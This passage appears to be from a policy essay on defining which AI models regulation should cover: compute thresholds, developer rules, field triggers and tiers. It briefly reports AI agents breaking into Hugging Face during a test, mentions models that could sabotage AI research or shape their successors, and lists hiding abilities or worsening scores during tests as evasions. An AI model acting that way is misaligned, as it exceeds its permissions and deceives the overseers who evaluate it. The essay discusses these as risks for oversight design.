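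One answer is to let regulators loosen the definition only when they have evidence that doing so is safe. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose something similar for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They argue for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but not because a rival has a better model. Developers would have to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. A definition based on these limits would treat a cheap copy like the original, because both are equally far ahead of people.

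Their proposal is still an outline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These gaps matter a great deal because, when a rule can be loosened on evidence of safety, its strictness depends on how strictly people judge that evidence.

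### Compute thresholds that fall

To keep covering a capability as training methods improve, a compute threshold has to fall each year by the same factor, g, as the compute needed for that capability. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula for this, and proposals for a treaty to halt work on superintelligence also use falling thresholds. They matter more for a treaty than for a reporting law, because if a ban on large training runs used a fixed threshold, better methods would eventually let developers build a forbidden system without breaking it.

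Regulators would have to guess g, and published estimates vary widely. The table starts from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and uses two estimates from the earlier section on training efficiency.

| Years after the start | Threshold if g = 2.5 | Threshold if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

If lawmakers set g at 2.5 and the true value is 6, then after three years the threshold will be about 14 times too high to catch the capability. If they set it at 6 and the true value is 2.5, the threshold will be about 14 times too low, and developers of harmless models will have to comply. At g = 6, the threshold would fall to 10^23 FLOP after about 31 months. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so the class of dangerous models would by then include almost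 every general-purpose model.

The rule's main strength is that developers can tell before training whether it applies to them, without testing what the model can do. The old frontier model stays in scope. A newer model that matches it with less compute is also in scope if its developer used ordinary training methods and regulators estimated g correctly. Developers can avoid the rule through distillation, as they can with a fixed compute threshold, unless the count includes the teacher model's compute. A few unusually efficient developers could also avoid it, because g describes a typical developer. The threshold also wouldn't fall fast enough to cover biology models, which can be dangerous at a tiny fraction of the compute.

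Each year, regulators could find the smallest training run that had reached a chosen level of ability and set the threshold a little below it. This would correct errors in g, but only after the first cheap model had appeared, and developers with secret methods would not appear in the data. Lawmakers might still prefer a fixed formula because it avoids a yearly political fight. A formula with a yearly correction would give developers some notice and limit how far the threshold could drift.

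The consequences of getting g wrong depend on what the threshold triggers. If the threshold is too low, a reporting law would make small companies fill out extra forms, but a treaty that bans training runs above the threshold would ban useful and harmless research. The treaty's members would therefore have strong reasons to argue about every reduction.

### Rules on developers instead of models

A law can cover companies instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. The test might be a company's spending on AI research or its revenue. The law would then cover everything the company builds, including small models, old models and models it uses only internally.

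Regulating companies rather than individual models fits dangers that arise before a release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, no product had reached customers, and the important factor was how the company isolated its experiments. Security against theft and incident response also depend more on the company than on any single model. Regulators would have few companies to watch and would not have to decide which of a company's many models counts as dangerous.

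Lifland and colleagues describe a set of duties that apply to each company as a whole and don't require a definition of a dangerous model. To slow the development of more capable models, each company would have to devote, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors with wide access inside the company would check these shares. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish the code and results of that work, with limited exceptions, so they would gain little by disguising other research as safety research.

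California's SB 53 combines developer-based and model-based definitions. Its main duties apply to companies above a revenue threshold, but only for their frontier models. A law based only on the developer would also cover a large company's cheap models.

A spending threshold for developers would still miss those who matter most once capabilities spread. A start-up that distils a leading model for a few million dollars spends too little to be in scope, as does a person who downloads an open model and strips out its safeguards. Even if the original developer is a covered company, its duties have little effect once the model is on other people's computers. A cheaper model that matches a leading one is therefore in scope only if a large company made it. The same is true of a narrow biology model, which a university laboratory could well have built.

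Defenders can reply that large companies discover most dangerous capabilities first, so their good practices also protect against later copies. A company that guards its weights and blocks suspicious bulk requests makes theft and distillation harder. This slows the spread, but hacking ability has still reached open models within four to seven months. Lowering the spending threshold would cover more of the companies that catch up, but it would also burden many small firms whose models pose no danger. Companies could also move risky work to a subsidiary or a contractor, unless the law counts affiliates together, as California's does.

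### Separate triggers for biology and other fields

None of the general measures covers the narrow biology model, but lawmakers can include such models by writing a separate criterion for each risky field. Executive Order 14110 did this with its interim threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Even that threshold was high for the purpose. AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations, so a biology model could have used almost a thousand times as much compute and still fallen below it. A threshold low enough to catch models like AlphaFold would also cover a good deal of ordinary academic research. And because the threshold applied only to models trained "mainly" on biological sequences, a developer could have avoided it by adding enough other data to make those sequences a minority of the total.

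A trigger based on capability avoids both problems. It might cover any model that can design a more transmissible virus, whatever its size and training data. But regulators would need specialists and a separate set of tests for each field. The most informative tests of a design tool involve making its designs in a laboratory, which can itself be dangerous. Regulators would also have to foresee which fields matter, because a trigger for biology would miss a narrow model that is dangerous in a field nobody thought of.

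Field triggers would not affect most other models, which is their best feature. A small company that makes a general chatbot would have no new duties unless the chatbot passed the threshold in one of the listed fields. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* offers a way to set these thresholds consistently. If regulators derive every threshold from the same limit on expected harm, they won't accidentally be stricter about chemistry than about hacking.

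### Tiers

Since each rule fails on some models, lawmakers can combine them and attach different duties to each. A simple scheme would have three tiers:

1. Models at the frontier, defined by comparison with the best models of the day, get the heaviest duties. These include close testing before release, outside auditors and strong protection against theft.
2. Models that have fallen behind the frontier, or were never there, but can still do a listed dangerous thing get lighter duties that don't expire. Their developers might have to register them, report serious incidents and check that new versions keep their safeguards.
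3. For all other models, and for copies that nobody can monitor, society relies on its own defences, such as faster software updates and the screening of DNA orders.

Regulators in other industries have long used tiered limits like these. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, an operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* reports that critics find this standard vague and say it causes excessive caution and stifles innovation.

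The main reason for tiers is to save staff time. For illustration, if a full review took two officials a year and a light one took one official a week, full reviews of 15 frontier models would take 30 official-years and light reviews of 500 lesser models would take about 11. Full reviews of all 515 would take 1,030 official-years, far beyond the capacity of any existing AI regulator.

In the test cases, the old frontier model moves from the first tier to the second when better models arrive, so its developer keeps some duties. The cheap model that matches it enters the second tier directly. So does the biology model, if its abilities are on the list of dangerous ones.

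The second tier is the hardest to run. It needs a fixed capability threshold, which brings the problems of testing many small models, and it keeps growing as more developers catch up. Its duties also mean little for an open model whose developer has vanished or is in a country that ignores them. Putting duties on companies that host open models would partly solve this, since many users rent access to a large model instead of running it themselves. Those duties would not reach people who run small models on their own computers, and only the defences in the third tier would help against those users.

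Tiers also create more boundaries to dispute. A developer gains from arguing that its model has dropped from the first tier to the second, just as EU providers can argue that their models are no longer among the most advanced. The developer gains less than it would under a single label, though, because some duties still apply in the second tier.

### How the options compare

| Rule | Old frontier model still on sale | Cheap new match | Narrow biology model | Burden on regulators and small developers | Easiest way around it |
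|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability threshold | Covered | Covered | Covered if the rule isn't limited to general-purpose models | High for both, because many small models need testing | Hiding abilities during tests |
| Perplexity limit | Covered | Covered only if its pretraining matches | Not covered | Moderate for regulators, who need auditors; low for small developers | Worsening the score on purpose, or adding reinforcement learning |
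| Tightening-only bar on general ability | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Grows every year for both | Lobbying for a high first bar |
| Falling compute threshold | Covered | Covered unless distilled or unusually efficient | Not covered | Low per model, but reaches more small developers each year | Distillation |
| Rules on developers | Covered if its developer is large | Covered if its developer is large | Covered if its developer is large | Low for regulators, none for small developers | Moving work to a small firm |
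| Separate triggers by field | Covered if dangerous in a listed field | Covered if dangerous in a listed field | Covered if above the trigger | Specialist tests for regulators; heavy for some university laboratories | Mixing in other training data |
| Tiers | Covered, with lighter duties over time | Covered, with light duties | Covered if its ability is on the list | Moderate for both | Arguing for a lower tier |

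The table assumes that someone can enforce each rule. If an open model's developer is abroad, "covered" may mean only that officials know about the model and can warn the people it puts at risk.

### Leaving the definition to move on purpose

Some lawmakers may reasonably prefer a definition that moves with the frontier and rely on other measures to protect against cheaper models. Their best argument is that a fixed line works only for dangers that someone has already described, and new abilities are hard to predict. Pachocki can't say which abilities will appear as perplexity falls further, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A rule that covers the newest and most capable models doesn't require anyone to predict their abilities.

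*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a required test protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles under close supervision and adding rules as knowledge improves. A list of dangerous capabilities is a specific rule and could become outdated in the same way, while a definition such as "the most advanced models" needs no updating.

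Schuett and colleagues' advice concerns the duties developers have, however, while a definition determines which developers have them. A vague duty can be useful because a regulator and a company can work out its meaning together, but a small developer facing a vague scope may not know whether it has any duties and may never contact the regulator to find out. Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is less likely to be true of the small firms that build cheaper copies.

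Some rules are designed so that the models they restrict change over time. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model to automate AI research only if the model finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine. The delay is meant to slow AI's acceleration of its own development, and to postpone the point at which models could sabotage that research or shape their successors to share their aims. Older models become available for research because people have had time to study them.

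That reasoning applies less well to copies. Under the nine-month rule, a company could use a two-year-old model for research but would have to wait to use a cheap new model of the same ability. A frontier-indexed definition, by contrast, tends to stop covering the copy soonest. The nine-month rule is more cautious, since a new copy may have flaws that the original didn't, and nobody has had time to find them.

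A moving definition protects people from cheaper models only if the duties on frontier developers lead to a warning that reaches defenders in time. For example, a law could require developers to tell the government when a model first crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and require the government to pass the information on. Without such a duty, defenders may not learn of the danger until a free model with the same capability comes out, even if the definition moves as intended.
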